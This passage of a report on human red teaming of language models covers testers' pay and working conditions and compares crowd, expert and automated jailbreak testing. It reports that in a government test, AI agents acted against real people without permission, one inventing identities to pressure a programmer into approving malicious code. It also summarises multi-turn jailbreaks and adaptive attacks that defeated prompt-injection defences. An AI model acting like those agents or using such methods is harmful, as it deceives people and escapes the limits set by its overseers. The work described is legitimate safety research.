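The workers in these cases who clearly put harmful requests to a model were in Ireland or were suing in the United States. The best-known accounts from poorer countries mostly describe other work, such as labelling and moderation in Kenya. Silva notes that Scale AI workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars reported earning less than the legal minimum. Dias found tasks in India, but the one she describes paid people to photograph their identity documents.

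There are hints that some contracted workers do adversarial testing. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan data worker with eight years' experience, says in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) that he has prompted the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but he doesn't describe what he wrote, and prompting can also mean asking for a recipe and rating the answer. Outsourced red teamers work in China, and earlier research refers to international crowdworkers in adversarial roles.

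This is weak evidence that large numbers of people in Kenya, the Philippines or India attack models under contract, and no evidence that they don't. Many workers have signed secrecy agreements and don't know who the client is, so the work could easily go on without the public hearing about it. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms, told AFP that one of them owed her about $900, but she could not name it because of the agreement she had signed. Covalen's staff had a union organiser and attention from the national press, which may explain why more is known about Dublin than about Nairobi or Manila.

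### Pay

Most published figures are for data work in general, and hardly any are for attacking models.

| Work | Place and date | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic text for OpenAI at Sama | Kenya, from 2021 | Under $2 an hour | Perrigo |
| Training Meta's AI at Sama (one worker) | Kenya, 2026 | About $230 a month before tax | Arends |
| Mixed data work (survey of 57 people) | Kenya, 2026 | Averages of about 21,850 shillings a month for women and 26,100 for men, or roughly $170 and $200 | WageIndicator |
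| Classifying posts for Meta through Appen | Brazil, about 2024 | $3.50 for a completed hour | Dias |
| Training Google's model through Appen | United States, 2023 | $14.50 an hour, up from $10 | Silva |
| Tasks on Outlier for experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish | Advertised in 2025 | $30 to $50 an hour | CTV News |

At Covalen, the same workforce moderated content and adversarially tested Llama. These workers earned an average of about €29,700 a year in mid-2025, and those who had joined the Communications Workers' Union demanded higher pay, among other things.

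Pay varies partly with skill and partly with location alone. The project that bought photographs of identity documents paid $25 per person in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico for the same pictures. Fairwork, a research project based partly at Oxford University, surveyed crowdworkers around the world and found substantially worse conditions in poorer countries, even where people did the same tasks equally well for the same client.

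Fairwork has also scored four of the 30 suppliers on Silva's list, and none reached 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, one protected workers' freedom of association, and none paid a living wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said its own safeguards keep earnings at or above the local minimum. Appen said it has since introduced rates at or above the minimum wage.

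In the Kenyan survey, pay often met a minimum but was still too little to live on. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten of the men earned what it estimated a self-employed data worker needs to live on, including costs such as electricity and internet access, and none of the women earned more than that. These percentages are only a rough guide because the survey covered 57 volunteers, recruited through a labour association during mass layoffs.

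AI developers say they set standards for their suppliers. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour, and OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair compensation and workplace safety. Anthropic's reply is the most useful of those the companies gave AFP because workers could compare the figure with their payslips, but only if they know that Anthropic is the client.

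### How long the job lasts

On April 16, 2026, Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi after Meta gave notice that it was ending their contract. Two months earlier, a Swedish newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, had reported on the intimate recordings that Meta's smart glasses collected. Grace told Arends that the task queues emptied around midnight on the day the article came out, and that managers began looking for whoever had talked to the press. She and several colleagues believe they lost the contract because of the article. Neither Meta nor Sama replied to Arends before publication.

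Employees in Ireland had more legal protection but not much more job security. In November 2025 Covalen put just over 400 jobs at risk, including more than 310 annotators, and said it would pay only the legal minimum in redundancy. One employee told The Journal that managers had praised the staff's work at a project meeting two weeks earlier. In April 2026 Covalen proposed cutting over 700 more jobs, roughly 500 of them held by annotators. The union estimated that the two rounds together would nearly halve the Dublin workforce. The Journal reported the second round alongside Meta's plans to cut about 8,000 jobs worldwide and spend up to $135 billion that year as it expanded its AI projects.

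The dismissed workers also had to wait six months before working on a Meta project for another contractor. Industry sources told The Irish Times (*Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform*, 2026) that such clauses are standard and leave people free to take other work. The union replied that many of the jobs are on Meta projects. The clause is harder on migrants because someone on a general employment permit has six months to find a new job, the same length as the ban.

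Platform workers can lose their jobs with even less notice. Kenyan workers say that in March 2024 Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, suddenly cut off their access without paying what it owed them. Scale AI said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Complaining can also be risky for employees. In September 2025 GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helped train Google's Gemini, fired almost 250 people in the United States after several had complained about pay and conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for them.

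This turnover is bad for the workers and probably bad for testing too. People get better at attacking a model as they learn which disguises work, so a vendor that dismisses 500 annotators loses much of what they learned.

### The strain of playing the attacker

Unlike moderators and labellers, who look at terrible material that other people have made, red teamers have to think of it themselves, put it into words and often speak as the person who wants it. They also have a reason to keep going, because the test succeeds when the model produces something harmful, so red teamers who are better at the job read worse replies.

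Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this kind of interaction can cause psychological harm of its own, and that red teamers' unmet mental-health needs are a workplace safety issue. They propose adapting protective habits from actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators, who face similar demands. Some of these habits are for individual testers and others are for the organisations that employ them.

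An actor who plays a murderer every night needs a way to leave the part behind, and some actors use a deliberate routine called de-roling. A tester who has spent the morning posing as a paedophile might benefit from one too. Therapists discuss difficult cases with a supervisor or colleagues. Conflict photographers may witness suffering they can't stop, and a contractor who gets suicide instructions out of a model may similarly never learn whether anyone fixed the problem. Common measures for content moderators include counselling and limits on time spent with the worst material.

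The argument is by analogy, so it doesn't show how many red teamers come to harm or which of the remedies would work for them. Still, the workers' accounts fit it. Bennett called the job gruelling. Former Cannes contractors said their colleagues were afraid of accidentally generating or storing child abuse material if a chatbot answered a prompt the wrong way. Moderators have less reason to fear this, because they didn't request the material they review.

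Contract work makes several of the remedies harder to provide. Scale AI says that its workers may stop a task at any time, but anyone paid by the task loses income by stopping. Secrecy agreements restrict what testers can tell a friend or partner about their day. Meta said in 2025 that it required outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, including access to mental-health resources, yet Covalen workers told The Journal that their wellness breaks had become shorter. At Sama, Grace didn't trust the counsellors because she saw them having lunch with senior managers. Employers could fix some of this quite cheaply, for instance by rotating people out of the worst roles at full pay and letting them choose a counsellor independent of the company.

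### The precedent of content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with content moderation partly to warn about what may happen to the workers. Social media companies' contractors moderated posts largely out of public view until journalists, researchers and lawsuits revealed what the work did to them. Gillespie and colleagues want computer scientists and social scientists to study the labour behind red teaming while its arrangements are still taking shape, so that the industry doesn't repeat the same mistakes.

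The evidence since their essay mostly supports them. The same contractors often do both content moderation and AI training. Covalen moderates Facebook and Instagram and also trains Llama, and Sama did both kinds of work for Meta. According to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, workers have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and trauma. Moderators from Spain to Ghana have taken legal action against Meta, and workers suing Scale AI have made similar complaints about disturbing content. Meta has argued that it was not responsible for the conditions of Kenyan workers hired by an intermediary, and Google made a similar argument about GlobalLogic.

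The comparison is less convincing on skill. A company can measure moderators by their speed and how consistently they apply its rulebook, but good attackers depart from the rulebook. A developer that wants real attacks therefore has a commercial reason to give testers time, information and decent pay. Outlier offers specialists $30 to $50 an hour, which suggests that companies already pay for scarce knowledge. Red teaming may therefore split into well-paid work for experts and badly paid work for people who go through lists of prompts.

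The badly paid job is also easier to automate, since software can already write and send prompts in bulk. Meta reportedly plans to have AI do 90 per cent of its content moderation by the end of 2026, though it says people will always help to review the most severe cases. It has also said it will rely less on outside vendors. If it treats prompt writing the same way, some of the contractors who spend their days pretending to be suicidal will no longer have to, but they will lose their jobs. One Covalen employee told Khalili that the annotators' work was "essentially training the AI to take over our jobs".

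## What do crowd and contract testers find, and what do they miss?

Developers seldom publish what contract testers find, and reporters have learned much more about the testers' pay than about their results. Most of the evidence on results comes from a few research projects and public exercises, whose organisers recorded who did the testing, how long they had and how often they succeeded. Some of the models tested are now old, but the differences between kinds of tester probably still matter as much.

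### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed account of crowd testing. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through the freelance site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

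The workers' job was to make an AI assistant behave badly. Anthropic asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. It also gave them a short list of example topics, which they didn't have to use. At each turn, the worker saw two replies from the assistant and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The testing was unscripted, since workers chose their own attacks and could react to what the assistant wrote.

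The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with four levels of safeguards, and didn't know which model they were attacking. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on the workers, or roughly $1.50 an attack.

Crowdworkers found no discernible difference between models with a simple safeguard, which shows the model examples of good behaviour, and models without it. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that this safeguard made models much less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. The crowdworkers also found that, among models Anthropic had trained on human feedback, the largest were harder to attack than the smaller ones. Size made little difference among the other models.

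Besides testing the models, Anthropic wanted to use the workers' choices between replies as training data for new safeguards, so almost half of the attacks went to a single model. A crowd was useful for this because it could produce a lot of data.

Workers judged about 35 per cent of their attacks successful, but other people often disagreed. Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among attackers and reviewers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The 35 per cent figure is therefore rough, even though it is based on nearly 39,000 attacks.

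The workers also differed greatly in output and skill. About 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, and some were particularly good at drawing out harmful replies. A developer that advertises 300 testers may be relying on a few dozen, and would benefit from knowing which of them are effective.

In the reviewed sample, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Attacks about lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism came up much less, probably in part because Anthropic had encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for unpleasant topics.

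Another weakness, repetitive attacks, comes from how testers were paid. On Mechanical Turk, people who finished sooner earned more per hour, and some reused one template for an insult over and over, changing only a word or two. Specialists in online safety had advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of quotas, mainly to spare workers stress, but Anthropic managed this only for the reviewers and a minority of the attackers. A fixed time limit would probably also push testers towards easy targets, since someone with only half an hour has little reason to start on something difficult.

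The largest gaps were attacks that nobody in the crowd tried. The models had learned some computer programming, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. Workers did ask about bombs and illegal drugs, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. Anthropic's own staff tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data.

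Workers might have produced some attacks on code if the instructions had asked for them. Anthropic had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and Ganguli and colleagues say they don't know the right balance between loose and detailed instructions. More detailed instructions would fill the gaps that the developer already knows about, but workers might then look nowhere else.

### Experienced testers at Scale AI

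Some paid testers have much more experience and training. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a team at Scale AI, whose freelancers have sued over pay and disturbing content. Nearly all of the team had already tested at least three leading language models before their release. All had university degrees, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. Scale AI gave them all the same training. Anthropic, by contrast, had mostly used people from a general task site and knew little about their expertise.

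The team used 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset to try to defeat four safeguards that researchers had recently developed. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, worked in an ordinary chat window, and could not see the model's internal workings. If the first tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second started from scratch. Reviewers checked the successes, and if they rejected one, a third tester could try. A language model made the final check.

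One of the four safeguards was CYGNET, a closed system. Its developers had reported a success rate of zero for the automated attacks they tried, but Scale AI's testers succeeded on 70.4 per cent of the requests. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the safeguard, and more than nine in ten needed more than one message.

Skill at attacking models didn't make up for a lack of subject knowledge, though. Li and colleagues also took a model that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology, and asked the testers to recover the missing knowledge on 43 questions. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to do this in 30 minutes. Li and colleagues then removed the time limit and ended the test after 240 hours of work in total. The testers still succeeded less often than against any of the other safeguards, although Li and colleagues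 graded these answers differently, so the success rates aren't strictly comparable. They suspect that an attacker would need specialist knowledge.

Scale AI sells human red teaming, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people can beat defences that resist automated attacks. But it published 537 of the successful conversations, after removing sensitive material, so other researchers can check part of the work. The results are also a poor guide to how often people could break a current commercial product, because the safeguards protected a small model from 2024 and the researchers added none of the extra filters that a product may have.

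However, people have continued to break newer models. Gray Swan (2025), which gave Scale AI access to CYGNET, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a prize competition that year.

### What software has taken over

Li and colleagues also ran six attack programs. On the three safeguards that allowed a direct comparison, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the programs'. The comparison favored the programs, because the researchers counted a request as a success if any one of the six got through.

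Two of the programs could use the model's internal workings, which the human testers never saw. But every program had to succeed in a single message, while the testers could hold a conversation. Li and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that human red teaming is better, partly because it costs far more. For the price of one skilled tester, a developer could run many more automated attempts.

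The automated attacks were also a poor guide to which safeguard was stronger against people. CYGNET resisted these attacks better than a similar safeguard called RR, but human testers broke CYGNET more often than RR. The programs also had more trouble than the testers getting models to produce some kinds of harmful content, such as harassment and bullying.

This comparison is now two years old, and the human lead has probably shrunk. Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT can now spread an attack over several messages.

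Software has taken over much of the work of writing attacks in bulk. Of the four popular red-teaming datasets that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare, Anthropic's 2022 collection contains attacks written by people, AdvBench (2023) contains 500 entries generated by AI, and HarmBench (2024) combines human and machine work.

The Mechanical Turk workers who reused a template did by hand what a short program could do for much less money. A developer that pays people to write 5,000 small variations on a burglary question is probably wasting its money and their time, and would get more from paying them to think of a question that isn't another variation.

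### What English-speaking testers miss

Scale AI's testers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada, and Anthropic's crowd workers all lived in the United States. That is typical of the field. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that institutions in richer countries produce the vast majority of AI datasets, including those for red teaming, and that most of the datasets use English prompts.

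Singapore's government has run two large exercises to see what this leaves out. In November 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industry, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries. Most were specialists in language, society and culture, not AI. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) counts the exercise among the largest public ones run by outside organisations.

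According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts worked out which stereotypes mattered most in each country. Gender came up in several countries, while India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance. The experts then tested four models, including versions of Claude and Llama, in English and their own languages. IMDA told them to act as ordinary users rather than attackers because it wanted to know how often bias appears in everyday use.

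An outsider could easily have overlooked some of what they found. One model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners in which the gambler had a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. A reader has to know Singapore to recognise these as ethnic stereotypes. Another model accepted a false and insulting meaning for a Thai idiom about women. Thai speakers often use the idiom to describe somebody clever or experienced.

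The experts flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators upheld 1,335 of those flags. They upheld 49.2 per cent of the flags in English and 67.2 per cent in the regional languages. The difference was larger in a catch-all category for "unique challenges", at 44.3 per cent in English and 77.3 per cent in the regional languages, though the experts flagged fewer than 200 replies in that category.

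IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards against cultural bias are weaker outside English. That may well be true, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how often an annotator agreed with a tester, not how often a model gave a biased answer. People connected with IMDA scored the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language, so stricter annotators in English could have produced some of the gap. The testers may also have been better at asking questions in their own languages. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the results and calls its findings indicative.

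This last problem matters much less to a developer deciding whom to hire. The experts found 927 confirmed failures in regional languages and 408 in English, so a team that worked only in English would have missed most of them, whether because the models were worse in Korean, for example, or because the Korean experts were better at testing in their own language.

In December, IMDA ran an online version for 308 people from seven countries. They flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators upheld 1,887, or 60.8 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent overall for the experts in Singapore. Each online participant found only about six failures, while each expert found about 25. The mix of countries and languages wasn't identical, but the similar rates are encouraging evidence for using a wider public to find bias.

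The scoring rules shaped what testers found. At the November event, they earned three points for a success with one prompt, two points with two prompts and one point with three. IMDA wanted short examples that it could later turn into benchmarks. It reports that 86.1 per cent of the successes took a single prompt, but the scoring had given testers a reason to use only one. The exercise was good at finding bias that appears immediately but was unlikely to find bias that builds up over a long conversation.

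### Does the language gap persist?

Fourteen countries took part in IMDA's second exercise in January 2026. This time, more than 80 testers tried to extract hidden information from simulated AI applications built on two medium-sized models. Their backgrounds included AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology, and all of them had practical training beforehand. They had three hours for seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language.

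GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that the applications were far more secure in English, but the figures in IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) are less uniform. IMDA sorted the attacks into four families and calculated the percentage of attempts that succeeded in each. In two families, attacks succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, at 52.5 against 21.6 per cent in one and 58.9 against 48.2 per cent in the other. In a third, the rates were almost the same, at 47.3 per cent in regional languages and 46.3 per cent in English. Attacks in the fourth family, which exploited social and cultural conventions, succeeded more often in English, at 37.6 against 26.3 per cent.

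The gap therefore persisted in 2026, at least in these applications, but not for every kind of attack. The regional figures are averages over 14 countries, which can hide large differences between languages. Testers faced the same challenges in both languages, so practice in one may have helped them in the other.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a short set of first observations, describes a tester who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the hidden text out of an application in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the first simple question worked. But the full report also describes a case in which the same Khmer question failed against one copy of an application and worked against another, although the copies differed only in their hidden text. The tester may therefore just have been lucky in Khmer.

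Better evidence for using local testers comes from attacks that didn't transfer between languages. Vietnamese participants solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes but had less success with the same approach on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean participants got further with everyday Malay than with formal Malay translated directly from English. If a developer translates its English test prompts and finds few failures, the model may still fail on prompts written the way local people speak.

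IMDA suggests that models have too little training in these languages to recognise a harmful request reliably, and it cites earlier research on GPT-4 in languages with little training data. Darshini Ramiah, one of the organisers, told GovInsider that the team couldn't say exactly which features of the wording made the difference. Whatever the cause, IMDA recommends that developers test each language they support separately, with native speakers, and repeat the tests because a single refusal proves little.

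Real products have similar problems. GovInsider describes a chatbot that the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, built to explain staff benefits. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai written in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of English and Thai. In one test in Thai, it named particular shares in a way an employee could have taken as investment advice. GovInsider doesn't report whether the same request failed in English, so we can't tell from this case whether the chatbot did worse in Thai. The case does show why a company should test a product in the languages its staff use, including mixtures.

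IMDA wants to automate more of this work because human testing and annotation take so many resources. Automation seems sensible for retesting failures that people have already found. But without local help, software would have had trouble identifying the names of three fictional prisoners as worth checking.

### Splitting up 50 hours

Suppose a developer can pay for 50 hours of testing on its burglary chatbot. It could hire 100 people for half an hour each, or one person for 50 hours. These numbers are illustrative.

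The chatbot has a failure that testers cannot find in their first five hours, because they must first learn how the safeguards respond. After that, a tester finds it at a steady rate of 0.1 per hour, or after ten more hours on average. At a steady rate *r*, the probability of finding a failure within *t* hours is 1 − exp(−*rt*).

The testers in the 100 short sessions find nothing, because each works for only half an hour and has no chance of success in the first five hours. Hiring 10,000 people for half an hour each would also find nothing. One person working for 50 hours has 45 hours left after the first five, and finds the failure with probability 1 − exp(−4.5), or about 99 per cent.

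If testers could find the failure at the same rate from the first minute, all 50 hours would count, however the developer divided them. The 100 sessions would then find it with probability 1 − exp(−5), also about 99 per cent. They might even be better, because the developer could run them all in one afternoon.

Other options fall between these extremes. If *n* testers share *T* hours equally and each needs *h* hours to prepare, they have *T* − *nh* useful hours in total, or none if each works *h* hours or less.

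| How the developer splits 50 hours | Chance of success if each tester needs 5 hours to prepare | Chance if no preparation is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 testers, half an hour each | 0% | 99% |
| 10 testers, 5 hours each | 0% | 99% |
| 5 testers, 10 hours each | 92% | 99% |
| 2 testers, 25 hours each | 98% | 99% |
| 1 tester, 50 hours | 99% | 99% |

Five testers with ten hours each do nearly as well as one tester with 50 hours, and using five would protect the developer against relying on a single bad tester. The Anthropic study suggests that this is a serious risk. A developer can use a small group instead of a crowd or a lone expert, but it has to give each tester enough time.

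A report that the chatbot "withstood 50 hours of human testing" would be true after the 100 sessions, and also in the rare case where the single tester found nothing. Only the single tester's result would be good evidence that this failure was absent.

The example assumes that all testers are equally able to find the failure, which favours the lone tester. Suppose the failure appears only in a language that 2 per cent of available testers speak, and that any of them would notice it within minutes. One randomly chosen tester has a 2 per cent chance of finding it, however many hours they work. A hundred randomly chosen testers have a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The developer could do better by hiring one speaker of the language, but only if it already suspected that the language was a problem.

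Results also depend on whether testers can learn from each other. The example assumes every session starts from scratch, and the published exercises mostly worked that way. Scale AI didn't let testers see earlier testers' notes, and IMDA banned collaboration during its 2026 challenge. Those rules make contests fair and statistics cleaner, but real attackers can share tips. If the hundredth tester could read what the first 99 had learned, the five hours of preparation might be needed only once. A vendor could arrange this cheaply with a shared log, if its secrecy rules allowed one and it didn't pay testers by the prompt.

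Short sessions with many testers therefore work well for finding failures that show up quickly, that an ordinary person can recognise, or that depend on something only a few people would think to ask. Examples include insults, stereotypes, bad advice in a neglected language and harmful answers to innocent questions. Short sessions are much worse at finding failures that emerge only after hours of learning how a particular defence behaves. When judging an answer takes expert knowledge, as with the biology questions, longer sessions may not help either unless the developer hires experts. A developer that gives a hundred people half an hour each could learn a lot about what its chatbot would tell casual users, but very little about what a skilled group could get from it in a month.

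## What does a strong adversarial evaluation involve?

An *adversarial evaluation* is a test in which skilled attackers pursue a stated harmful goal, adapt to the defences and report what it took to succeed or fail. A developer needs one to learn what a skilled group could get from its chatbot in a month. Besides giving good attackers plenty of time, the developer has to decide before they start whom they represent, exactly what they will attack and what would count as a break. Afterwards it has to fix what they broke and let them try again.

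A contractor who writes prompts usually takes part only in the middle of this procedure. Whether that matters depends on what the developer wants to know.

### The attacker and the target

The procedure starts with a threat model. Anthropic's tests of its *classifiers*, separate AI models that read the questions and answers passing through Claude and block dangerous ones, are a well-documented example. The threat model in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is a person without scientific training who seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs help with many steps, so they would need a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all their questions. The researchers call this a *universal jailbreak*, and they asked testers to find one.

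A partial jailbreak might not be enough for a project with many steps. As a rough calculation, if an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative. It treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a real attacker might find a missing step elsewhere.

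Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He is right if the attacker is a trained chemist stuck on one step, who may need only a partial jailbreak. The same jailbreak could be useless to a novice, so nobody can score the test properly until the developer has specified the type of attacker.

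Prompt-writing tasks usually list the harms to test for without describing an attacker. This is reasonable when the harm doesn't depend much on who asked, as with a racist reply or bad advice to a distressed teenager.

The developer must also specify which model and safeguards the testers will attack. Anthropic's testers attacked a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it tested that version with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of human testing apply only to the prototype.

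The software around the model matters too. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the setup had an error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifier. But an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, and they concluded that testers should attack the surrounding software as well.

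Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off. In a July 2026 test, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disabled the filters against hacking to measure the most that the models could do, according to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026). Tests of unguarded models don't show how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

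A scripted test can be better than a human attacker for comparing many models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the London group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2 per cent of cases, compared with 16.9 per cent for users who said they were safety researchers. People improvising their attacks couldn't have made such a clean comparison, because every conversation would have been different. But the two models that provisionally passed had resisted only the group's requests, and an attacker could write different ones.

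### Attackers with the right skill and access

Anthropic recruited its testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers. Only about 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them. Reporting the number of people invited would therefore overstate the number of active testers by more than a factor of two.

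The contractors in this group did adversarial work because they had a difficult goal, freedom to choose their methods and a reward for reaching it. Contractors with a quota of 40 prompts a day may be just as talented, but they have little chance to use that talent.

Some threat models call for more specialised attackers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express, describes four experts at the AI Security Institute asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of questions until it complied. A typical prompt writer has neither the software nor the training to build it. That doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know what an unskilled user might find by accident.

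Testers should have at least as much access as the real adversary. Security researchers traditionally go further and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy is fragile. Anthropic gave participants help that a novice asking about weapons would not get. It described its system to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more.

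In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. They tested MELON, which protects AI assistants from prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material they read). MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same actions both times, MELON flags them as caused by hidden instructions. An attack program succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without information about this design, and in 95 per cent when the researchers gave it full details.

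Full access is sometimes too dangerous to give. In its July test, the AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access like a real attacker's to measure how well they could hack. ETV Bharat reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. One agent made up several online identities to pressure a programmer into approving malicious code. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its work by October 1, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits make the tests safer but less like the attacks they are supposed to represent.

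### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and his co-authors, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against an *adaptive attacker*, who studies a particular defence and changes approach when an attempt fails. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers usually test such defences with old attack prompts or with general-purpose attack programs that they haven't adjusted to the defence.

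In all the new attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed prompts, checked how well each one worked, and revised the most promising. In some experiments the attacker was software, which either learned from a score or kept altering its best prompts. In others, the attackers were people in an online competition with more than 500 participants. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and $8,000 to the overall winner.

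In general, the defences blocked only particular attacks, and most failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them, which try to keep the assistant focused on the user's actual request, had let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive software beat both in over 95 per cent of cases. The failure rate of another, which trains the model on examples of prompt injection, rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. PIGuard, the most resistant of four separate filters, still failed in 71 per cent of cases.

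Nasr and colleagues also compared people with software on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the software succeeded in 69 per cent. But the researchers acknowledge that they were comparing hundreds of people with a single run of the software. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the software. As a group, people competing for prizes seem to have outperformed the software in 2025, though most of them probably did not do so individually.

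The study is strong evidence that the defences' original scores overstated how well they resist attack. It is less useful for deciding which defence to buy, because the researchers tested them in different ways and set out to learn whether each could be broken, not how hard that was to do. They also let the attack software see each filter's confidence score, which many real attackers couldn't see. A filter that fails against an adaptive attacker can still stop casual ones, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for that.

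In scripted testing, testers by definition don't adapt their prompts. It is the right choice when a developer has just updated a model and wants to know whether old failures have come back, because the results are comparable only if the prompts stay the same.

### What counts as success

A jailbroken model can produce an answer that sounds alarming but is useless. To exclude such answers, Anthropic put its forbidden questions to a version of the model without safeguards and listed the key points in its answers. Another AI model then checked how many of those points a tester's jailbreak had obtained. An answer counted towards a payment if it contained at least half as many key points as the version without safeguards typically gave. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, which required about the same level of detail as that version gave.

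Testers soon found ways around the grading scheme. Some reworded a forbidden question until it was hardly harmful. Others got the model to write at such length that its answer covered enough points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had mainly exploited the grading instead of defeating the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues had the same problem with software, which in one experiment raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

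Even a genuine jailbreak may make a model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up study, tested two jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 per cent right, but only 49 per cent with one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent with the other. A novice who used the second would get a wrong answer about two times in three and might not notice. The researchers still regard such jailbreaks as a concern, because the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

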